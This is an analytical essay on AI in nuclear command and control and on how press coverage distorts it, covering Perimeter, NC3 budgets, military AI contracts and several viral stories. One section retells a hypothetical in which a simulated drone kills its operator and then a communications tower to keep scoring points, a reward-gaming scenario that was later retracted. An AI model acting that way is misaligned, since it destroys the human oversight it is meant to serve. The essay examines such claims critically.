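"Nuclear-related" describes the platform, not the AI's task. Software that spots defects on a missile production line has no part in firing the missile. Guidance software on a DF-26 steers the missile after someone has decided to launch it. A headline such as "China puts AI in its nuclear missiles" could therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about who controls them.

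Saalman offers her list as a starting point for talks between the three governments and doesn't claim that it shows machines controlling launches. For an analyst worried about launch decisions, the Chinese early-warning entries deserve the most attention, because an error in those systems could cause a false report of an attack to reach the leadership.

### The "AI commander"

In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran the headline "Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander in a PLA laboratory". The story was based on a paper in a Chinese journal of command and simulation. The researchers, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, worked at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang.

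According to the newspaper, the PLA runs large computer war games that need somebody to play the top commander, but real senior commanders rarely have time, so the team wrote software to play the part. They modelled its personality on an experienced strategist and could adjust it. They also limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does. In the simulation, it could make decisions without human help.

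The article made clear that the software was confined to a laboratory and that the PLA reserves real command for people. The headline kept "laboratory" but added "cage", which suggests that the software might otherwise escape. Readers who remember only "AI commander" will probably think China has appointed one. The software is more accurately described as an unusually elaborate computer opponent for staff exercises.

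A journal paper like this shows that the authors worked on a problem and that the journal accepted their account of it. It may also show that a prototype ran in a simulation. The authors' employer affects how much more an analyst can infer. A military college that trains officers for joint operations has a direct interest in the subject, so its paper is better evidence of PLA thinking than the 2022 article Saalman cites from Dalian Maritime University, in which a civilian academic argued that AI could make nuclear early warning more reliable. But a college doesn't set requirements for the forces. A contract to install the software at a working headquarters, or reports of its use in a live exercise, would be much stronger evidence.

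The paper also has little to do with nuclear weapons. It describes a simulated commander of a joint campaign, in which the army, navy and air force fight together. Saalman cites a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (a US Air Force research centre) which found that nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign command. If so, even an AI that actually held the simulated commander's job would be outside the nuclear chain of command.

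Chinese specialists also publish many doubts. Yuan (2026), a policy brief on Chinese writing about AI and nuclear weapons, covers both the benefits and the risks these specialists see in combining the two. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* discusses at length the technical barriers that worry them. An analyst who collects only papers by enthusiasts will make the PLA look more determined than it is.

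### American NC3 budgets

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear spending than China does. The Pentagon's budget requests describe what many research budget lines pay for, and congressional staff summarise the larger programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon is replacing many parts of its NC3 architecture. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that modernising command, control, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years.

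The US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) programme is real, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US Strategic Command has been the single operational commander for NC3 since 2018. But the programme's purpose is to replace ageing equipment. Satellites, aircraft and radios would need replacing even if AI didn't exist, so the programme's total cost doesn't show the size of any AI effort.

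There is also no single budget line to look for. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) complains that responsibility for NC3 is still divided among too many organisations. A contract for a new communications terminal could include AI software as a small part without mentioning it in the title. Hays also describes a shift from analogue to digital equipment. AI needs digital equipment, but so does almost every other modern improvement, so a digital upgrade is only weak evidence that AI will follow.

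General Cotton's 2025 written testimony to Congress, in which US Strategic Command asked for data scientists, is more informative than the totals. In a passage that Hays quotes, Cotton wrote that his command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". That is a statement of intent, and much firmer than his remark the year before that the command was exploring the technology. But he also wrote of a "gap" to bridge, which suggests that adoption in the nuclear systems themselves was still incomplete.

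Besides the data scientists, Cotton asked for computing platforms that could handle several levels of classified data. Analysts can look for both in later budgets. Even if Congress pays for them, their stated purpose is decision support. But the word "accelerate" should worry anyone who shares Shanahan's concern that AI will speed up nuclear decisions.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

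In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept (2026) reported on the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which could describe almost anything an army does. The $200 million is a ceiling and doesn't show how much the Pentagon spent. The Pentagon may also decide not to field the prototypes.

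The terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in early 2026 reveal more than the stated purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* recounts that Anthropic insisted the military not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts allowing any lawful use, and it responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk".

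The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's condition shows that officials wanted to keep the option of using Claude models in a fully autonomous weapon, but it doesn't show that they intended to do so. Even without such a plan, they would probably have rejected the condition if they objected to a supplier deciding what the military may do.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. It said that it too had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, as well as "high-stakes automated decisions". Tech Policy Press found it perplexing that the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for demanding. The contract language OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. At least part of the explanation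 is therefore that OpenAI's clause mostly repeated limits the government had already set, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit of its own.

Neither company's list mentions nuclear weapons. Anthropic's condition would presumably have ruled out a machine that launches missiles by itself, and OpenAI's bar on high-stakes automated decisions presumably does too. Neither would clearly stop a model from summarising warning data or recommending a response to a president. Even an unredacted contract wouldn't show how officers would treat that recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from CNA, a US research organisation that works for the navy, lists misplaced trust in AI, the loss of human skills and shrinking time for decisions among the risks. These risks depend on training and circumstances at least as much as on what the supplier delivers.

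Analysts can use clauses of this kind to identify other documents to watch. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that no act of Congress specifically addresses autonomous weapons, so the specific limits come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. If a contract permits whatever law and policy permit, the Pentagon can change what the model may do by revising the directive, without a new contract for analysts to find.

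## Known systems: Russia's Perimeter and AI in current operations

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, is the closest thing on the public record to a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Contracts and technical papers describe software but seldom the rules for using it. Outsiders know more than usual about Perimeter's rules because several of the men who designed or ran it talked after the Soviet Union collapsed.

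### How Perimeter works

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a response. David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist and author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the United States had encouraged this fear. A directive Jimmy Carter signed in 1980 targeted the Soviet leadership, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Soviet leaders would know. They also worried that the Pershing II missiles NATO planned to put in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

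Perimeter let a leader who received a warning delegate the decision instead of making it in those few minutes. The steps below combine Hoffman's description with those of Bruce Blair and Valery Yarynich. Blair, a nuclear scholar and former missile launch officer, described the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build it, described it to Wired for Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

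1. In a crisis, the general staff (the top military command) switches Perimeter on by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message carries part of the codes that otherwise stop lower ranks from launching.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an attack, the system checks its links to the general staff. If a link still works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because someone with authority is presumably alive.
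4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a spherical concrete bunker deep underground. Hoffman puts their number at three or four.
5. If the officers launch, a buried antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order.
6. The surviving missiles fire on that signal, without any action by their own crews.

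On this account, Perimeter delegates launch authority to a handful of officers rather than to a machine. The system checks whether the conditions for delegation hold, and the officers decide whether to launch. Everything after that is automatic, so the officers replace all the missile crews who would otherwise have to act, any of whom might refuse.

Those officers would be under enormous pressure to fire. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a soldier alone underground, with a checklist in front of him and every sign that his country had just been destroyed, would surely launch. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

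### The automatic version

People use the name "Dead Hand" for two different things, which causes much of the confusion. Hoffman reserves it for a fully automatic design with nobody in the bunker. He says Soviet planners drew up that design but thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers, so they built a "human firewall". Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several automatic designs before 1985.

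Other insiders disagreed. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, collected interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an interviewer that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles. Light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he said the system was off and Russia would activate it only during a crisis.

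Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the sensors and the trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the automatic launch system "was never realized". Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, had rejected it. Surikov added that Akhromeyev did so on the advice of Korobushin, who had himself described the system as real.

Surikov is probably the better witness on this point. He was admitting that his own design had not been approved, whereas Korobushin was telling an American that the US plan to target Soviet leaders "would have been futile". Korobushin's interview is also known only from a researcher's summary of notes, which could have left out a remark about the bunker crew. Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the chief of the general staff on strategy, also said that the Soviets had rejected automatic triggers as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a former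 Central Committee official who had sat in on Korobushin's interview, said that Perimeter was operational but not completely automatic.

Blair's 1993 account seems to support the automatic version because it described the apparatus as almost totally automated, but it also said that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". By 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic. The disagreement is therefore over whether the people in the bunker may refuse to launch. Yarynich insisted that they "can" launch, and asked Thompson to underline the word. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, also holds that the system needs a human action before it fires.

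The Soviets therefore more likely built the crewed version, though the evidence is weaker than the number of books and articles suggests, because Hoffman, Thompson and Blair all relied partly on Yarynich. Surikov and Danilevich support the claim that the high command rejected an automatic trigger, but that doesn't establish what the officers' orders were.

Short descriptions tend to obscure this question. RAND, a US research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without "real-time commands from national leadership". That is true of both versions, since the duty officers aren't national leaders. Reuters called it "semi-automated" when reporting Medvedev's taunt (Osborn, 2025). That is closer to Yarynich's account but still leaves unclear which part is automatic.

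### What the system was for

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviets themselves. A leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, nothing would happen, and if it was a real attack, the country could still retaliate. This convinced Thompson, who told KPBS (2009) that Perimeter had made people safer overall.

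It also helps explain why the Soviets kept the system secret, which makes no sense for a weapon meant to frighten Americans. Hoffman offers another explanation: the Soviets feared the United States would find a way to strike it. He admits he has no proof of this. He thinks the secrecy made Perimeter more dangerous.

The account of Perimeter as self-restraint comes from men recalling their own work 25 years later, and other testimony does not fit it well. Korobushin, who was responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, said the main aim was to be able to launch as soon as American launches were detected. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to all the launch sites. Surikov went further and said that the Soviet posture was really to strike first, because knowledgeable people doubted that their forces could respond effectively after absorbing an attack. Perimeter might still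 have calmed a leader who was inclined to wait, but the generals seem to have put much of their effort into being able to launch without waiting.

### How outsiders found out

Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, and the Soviets kept it secret even from their own arms negotiators. According to Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012), the colonel cautiously shared the details with Blair in the early 1990s. Blair interviewed other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. Blair published the story in the New York Times in October 1993. Yarynich did not defect. He later wrote a book about nuclear command, which Blair's organisation published in 2003, and he died in Moscow.

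Korobushin had told the Pentagon's contractor about the system ten months before Blair's article. The public could not read the interviews until 2009, when they came out with the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

Even published information about Perimeter did not reach some senior officials. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when the system entered service, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. James Woolsey, who was running the CIA when Blair's article appeared, reacted in 2009 as though it were news: "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The lead Soviet arms negotiator said that nobody had ever told him about it, so even an honest denial from him in the 1980s would not have been evidence that the system didn't exist.

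In 2011, General Sergei Karakayev, the serving commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed to a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. His statement outweighs a claim by Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the specialist blog Russian Defense Policy, includes Timoshenko's account and a translated interview from November 2018. In that interview, Viktor Yesin, a retired general who was chief of staff of the missile forces in the 1990s, said Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved".

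### Whether Perimeter now contains AI

The logic Yarynich described is a chain of if-then checks that 1980s electronics could run, and nothing in it learns from data. Under Mishra and Reiner's broad definition, which includes old rule-based warning software, Perimeter may have contained AI from the beginning. But people who say Russia has added AI to its doomsday machine usually mean modern learning software, and there is no public evidence that Russia has added any.

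There is evidence that Perimeter has been upgraded. Yarynich said in 2009 that Russia was continuously upgrading it, and Yesin described it as "improved". In November 2020 Putin called for continued modernisation of nuclear command and control. The Moscow Times (2020) reported his remarks and added a paragraph saying that Perimeter would "automatically trigger" missile launches. A reader could easily combine these statements into a story about a new, intelligent Dead Hand.

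But an upgrade is as weak a sign of AI here as in American NC3. Timoshenko writes that Kazbek, the main system for passing on the leadership's nuclear orders, reached the end of its service life in 1993. Repairing it was difficult because the Soviet collapse had left most microelectronics factories in other countries, and the rules forbade imported parts that might contain bugs. "Improved" could therefore mean new circuit boards or better radios. Yesin didn't describe any sensors, as the blog's author noticed.

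Learning software would probably add little to the trigger anyway because, as Thompson points out, confirming a nuclear explosion on one's own soil is far easier than confirming a missile launch on the other side of the world. AI would be more useful in the early-warning network that a leader relies on when deciding whether to switch Perimeter on. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book Podvig edited, assumes that a serious international crisis would precede almost any decision to use the weapons. In such a crisis, a false warning could lead a leader to activate Perimeter even if the system itself had not changed since 1985.

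An analyst could take the claim about AI more seriously after seeing a written requirement from the missile forces, a technical paper from the Leningrad design bureau that developed Perimeter, or testimony from another insider like Yarynich.

### Poseidon and the word "autonomous"

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, is often called "autonomous". Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a drone crossing an ocean at depth has to steer itself. It doesn't have to choose its target or decide whether to attack, because people can do both before they launch it. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that it had run for a time on its reactor, but the test was evidence about the launch and the engine, not about whether the drone makes those decisions.

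No public evidence shows that Russia has set up its Poseidon drone to wait off an enemy's coast and determine without human input whether war has begun. A drone that did so would be a much more alarming weapon, and it would have full delegated launch authority.

### AI in the Iran war

The American military already uses AI in its operations, though mostly in conventional ones. The most notable recent case is the Iran war, where AI supported decision-making through intelligence analysis and planning, as Scharre and Depp described.

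The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) gives AI much more credit. It attributes to AI the "frictionless decapitation" of Iran, in which American and Israeli bombing killed the supreme leader and many of his senior commanders. The success of the strikes doesn't prove this. Informers, intercepted calls and ordinary staff work can also locate a leader, and an outsider who sees only the result can't tell how much the software contributed.

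The same problem arises when a strike goes wrong. A deadly strike on a school in Iran drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Wreckage shows what a missile hit, but not whether a program proposed the target, whether the program had outdated information, or how long the person who approved the strike spent checking the target.

Witnesses raised that last concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets, and it leaves people less time to intervene. Lin's worry about a president who knows only what the software reports applies equally to an officer approving an air strike.

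### The "back seat" judgement

The New Republic argued that the AI used in Iran was now coming to the nuclear arsenal, citing government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. Three days later, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The magazine mainly discusses "left of launch" operations, which stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by hacking, sabotage or bombing. It traces the term to a 2014 memo on missile defence by the heads of the US Army and Navy. Software that finds launchers for this purpose could belong to conventional forces and have no connection to American NC3. Scharre and Depp could therefore count it as intelligence analysis, though it would still matter to the country whose launchers it found.

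Scharre is well placed to judge the Pentagon's priorities, since he led the group there that drafted the original Directive 3000.09. But he and Depp now work outside government, so their view is good evidence against a large nuclear AI effort but weaker evidence against a small secret one. They also limited it to "the time being", and the conventional work could change the situation. If other governments conclude from Iran that AI helps the United States find and kill leaders, they will share the fear that led the Soviets to build Perimeter.

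### What satellites and missile tests can show

On 13 November 1984 US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what seemed a routine test. According to Blair, it was an exercise of Perimeter. The general staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East.

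The Americans saw both missiles but did not recognise the system being tested. The test was unusual in how the second missile received its order, and the 40-minute gap between the missiles was a clue only to someone who already suspected they were connected.

Recognising the command rocket wouldn't have shown who made the decision either. The crewed and automatic versions could use the same rockets and antennas, and their tests could look identical from outside. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so a test would be no evidence for either version. The United States also had command rockets during the Cold War, along with airborne crews who could order retaliation if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Blair wrote that American commanders had held authority to retaliate in circumstances much like those that would trigger Perimeter. The two countries used similar hardware under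 different rules, which photographs couldn't show.

Satellite images are still valuable for finding large or moving objects, such as new silos, antennas and submarines leaving port, and for showing where a state is digging. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days inside a mountain in the Urals, trying to get a radio signal out of a command post that crews were still blasting from the rock. A satellite might have photographed the construction site, but not the instructions for the officers who would work there. Replacing those officers with a program would require no new tunnel for a satellite to detect.

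Failure to see an automated launch system is weak evidence that none exists, and observers who can see a bunker still learn little about what happens inside. Perimeter was on duty for more than eight years before Blair described it publicly. Even Yarynich, who had visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, wasn't sure by 2009 whether the crew would launch with a button, a key or some other kind of switch.

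## How press reports turn a remark into a programme

Blair's 1993 newspaper article revealed a real system that Moscow had hidden for eight years. Other articles have described weapons tests that never took place, and someone who reads only the headline can't easily tell the difference. These false reports can arise without anyone lying. A speaker tells a hypothetical story in the past tense, or a reporter shortens "could, in some conditions" to "can". An editor writes a headline that goes further than the text, as with the "AI commander", and adds a picture of a Terminator. Other outlets then rewrite the story without calling anyone, and any correction reaches fewer people.

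### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when several reports look independent but come from one source. Suppose an official passes a rumour to a journalist and five outlets repeat her story. An intelligence officer abroad reads all five and files an assessment that "multiple sources" confirm the rumour. If that assessment leaks, the journalist can quote it as proof that she was right, although it adds no evidence to the original rumour.

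News agencies exist so that hundreds of papers can print one reporter's work. This repetition is harmless unless readers count each copy as separate evidence, since a dozen retellings of one story are worth roughly one report. Analysts avoid this mistake by tracing the attributions back to a document or a person who was there. Outlets that did their own reporting usually add something, such as a new witness, while those that copied often share an odd phrase or a mistake.

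### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up his talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer in the Terminator films.

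Press reports quoted Hamilton describing a drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving final approval. "We were training it in simulation," he said. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

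On 1 June Vice's technology site Motherboard ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and the story spread worldwide. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. By 2 June the society had added a note in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He explained that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to". He still considered the outcome plausible.

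Reporters repeated Hamilton's words fairly accurately. Hamilton himself had described a hypothetical as something that happened, so comparing the headlines with the quotation wouldn't have exposed the error, but calling the Air Force before publication might have.

The Air Force would also have had reason to deny a real test, so its denial alone is weak evidence. But Hamilton's correction is probably true, because the original story isn't quite coherent. If the drone needed a human's permission to fire, killing the operator would have ended its chances of scoring. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless someone stopped it, and if the simulation's programmers had also made it possible for the drone to destroy the operator and the tower. The story also closely resembles a stock example AI researchers use, in which a machine rewarded for a narrow score pursues it in ways nobody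 wanted.

The Air Force had a real programme at the time. In December 2022, AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, over California with pilots aboard as a precaution. Those flights were much better evidence of what the Air Force was building.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. One paragraph described fighting a year earlier, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli. The panel wrote that their convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and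 called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The "or" in the panel's wording makes it unclear which machines hit the convoys, and "remotely engaged" could suggest a person at the controls. The panel didn't establish that anyone used the drones' ability to attack without a data link, and it reported no death caused by a Kargu-2. But the panel wrote in its next paragraph that both kinds of weapon continually harassed the retreating troops, so it did believe that somebody had used the drones in combat.

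Few people noticed the paragraph until Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 20 May. His article, "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly", said the attack would be a historic first "if anyone was killed". A week later *New Scientist* kept the uncertainty in its headline, "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". The *New York Post* dropped it and ran "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to". The quoted phrase also replaced the convoys and retreating forces with a single person. On 1 June NPR ran the headline "A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own Was Used In Combat, U.N. Says", although the U.N. panel had not said that the drone had a mind.

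That June the head of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. STM had previously advertised the Kargu's autonomous abilities. It had a commercial reason to exaggerate them to customers and another to play them down once people were calling the drone a killer robot, so neither the advertising nor the denial settles what happened in Libya.

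Whether the case was a "first" also depends on the definition of autonomy. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, without anyone approving the individual target. On the best reading of the UN report, Kargu-2s were probably used in Libya, but nobody has shown publicly whether they chose their own targets. People who now call the case a debunked myth also go beyond the evidence.

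### A Chinese ship and a false report

The story of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly intercepted in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, came from CNN, which published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) on 18 September, with "sources say" at the end of the headline. The analyst behind the false report worked at Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) to reach its conclusion about nuclear weapons parts. The analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called the operation off.

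The sources did not all vouch for the same things.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and "another source" |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| An operation against a Chinese ship could have led to armed conflict | CNN, in its own words |

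CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. All the sources were anonymous, but four people supported the central claim, which is fairly good evidence for a secret operation. The remark about a war is one person's opinion of what might have followed.

Some outlets stayed close to this account, including the shipping site gCaptain, in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), and The Straits Times, in the news agency AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (2026), for Gulf News, made the target China rather than one ship. Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026), on the technology site Engadget, changed the boarding to an attack, with a summary line saying that the United States "nearly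 attacked" the vessel. Brittiney V's newsletter piece *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026) described the ship as "Almost Struck".

The Daily Beast also shifted the blame from a false report to the Pentagon's whole AI strategy. Its article, Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), attributed "almost started a war" to "insiders" in the line below the headline. CNN had one source, who was talking about the false report. The strategy does encourage staff to experiment with AI, but CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a government system or a commercial product, so nobody outside knows whether the analyst had it because of the strategy.

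Other changes were in the body of the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited the detail about aircraft to "the two other sources", while Brittiney V credited it partly to "a fifth". CNN's "another source" doesn't clearly support either. The Jerusalem Post also wrote that a special operations analyst discovered the AI's role, when that analyst had actually made the mistake. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state-run tabloid Global Times, attributed the war remark to "CNN's sources". The text of Shafirko (Шафирко, 2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti, correctly attributed the remark to one source, but the headline attributed the near-war to CNN.

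Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) appeared the same afternoon. Four hours later the site published *‘Truly alarming’* (2026), about social media reactions to the news. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), mostly a long and accurate extract from CNN, followed the next day. Biddle's article, published ten days after CNN's, brings the count to thirteen retellings, eight of which mentioned a war at the top of the page. They aren't a random sample, but none added a new witness to the incident.

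### How close it came to war

Something similar happened without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The case shows that a false accusation against a Chinese ship can end in a diplomatic quarrel rather than fighting, though the 2026 plan was more dangerous because it involved an armed boarding during a war.

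Biddle went furthest, writing that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". That would have taken several more steps. If, to use invented numbers, there was a 10% chance that the boarding led to shooting, a 10% chance that the shooting led to war and a 10% chance that the war turned nuclear, the chance of nuclear war would have been 1 in 1,000, and extinction less likely still. That would be an appalling risk to take based on a chatbot's output, but it is too small to justify the word "almost".

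### The senators' letter

Four days after CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general full access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), gives no sign that they had confirmed the incident through secret briefings, even though two of them, Mark Warner and Jack Reed, are their party's senior members on the intelligence and armed services committees. It cites "a public report" and refers to "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a confident falsehood produced by a model. IANS, an Indian news agency, called the failures "reported" in its opening sentence but not in its headline.

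If a later article cites the letter as confirmation of CNN's story, the reporting will be circular. An inspector general who interviewed the analyst and read the chatbot's records would provide independent evidence.

The senators also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The strike hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which identified two central failures: officials missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and military computer systems did not share information. The Decoder's full headline continues "but missed a note saying one was a school", so readers could easily think the AI missed the note. "AI bombed a school" would be a poor summary of what investigators reportedly found,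 although AI may well have contributed, and the outdated data and the missed note could be parts of the same failure.

### A false finding in a familiar format

The ship case also matters to open-source analysts because the chatbot produced the kind of evidence they look for. Intelligence that a ship is carrying nuclear components would normally be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. Schuler suggests that the standard format made the false finding look like conventional intelligence work. Officers trust that format because they expect a trained person to have checked the sources, but a language model can reproduce the layout and tone without any checking.

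Mixing public and secret material is also dangerous because a chatbot could copy a false claim from a website into a classified report, where readers would take it for confirmation from a secret source. There is no evidence that this happened with the ship, and nobody has explained publicly how the chatbot went wrong. But Schuler, citing CNN, writes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. In this case, the officials found the error by checking how the analyst had produced the report.

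### Research on exaggeration and corrections

Most good measurements of exaggeration come from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases issued by 20 British universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 related news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article.

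| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases that reporters received. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. But the differences are large, and Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerating got a university more coverage.

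Defence reporting may work differently, because it relies more on leaks and speeches than on press releases. Still, Hamilton's story was wrong before any newspaper reported it, and armed forces also issue misleading announcements. In April 2017 the US Navy announced that the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* had cancelled a port visit and was heading north. Hot Air's *Carried away* (2017) describes the announcement as a thinly veiled message to North Korea, and recounts how major newspapers and networks spread talk of war for days. The carrier had first sailed the other way, to an exercise with Australia, as the Navy's own photograph of it near Indonesia revealed.

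Corrections tend to arrive after people have lost interest in the original claim. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, compared online attention to 3,851 scientific papers that journals later retracted with attention to similar unretracted papers. The retracted papers received more attention after publication, including in the news. By the time of the retraction, interest in the findings had run out and people were mostly discussing the retraction itself. A retraction is more formal than a colonel's clarification, so this evidence applies only loosely to military news.

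People who never open an article are also unlikely to see a correction buried in it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that people shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Motherboard rewrote its headline after Hamilton's correction, but people had already seen and shared the original.

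Corrections help people who read them. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 experiments with 6,527 participants. On average, a correction removed most, but not all, of the false information's effect. People may therefore stay misinformed mainly because corrections don't reach them, rather than because they refuse to believe them.

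### When the denial is false

Reporters have also exposed real programmes that officials denied. In March 2013 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. In June the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. An analyst who trusted Clapper's denial as readily as the Air Force's would have been wrong about the agency. The drone story had no such document behind it and rested on one man's anecdote.

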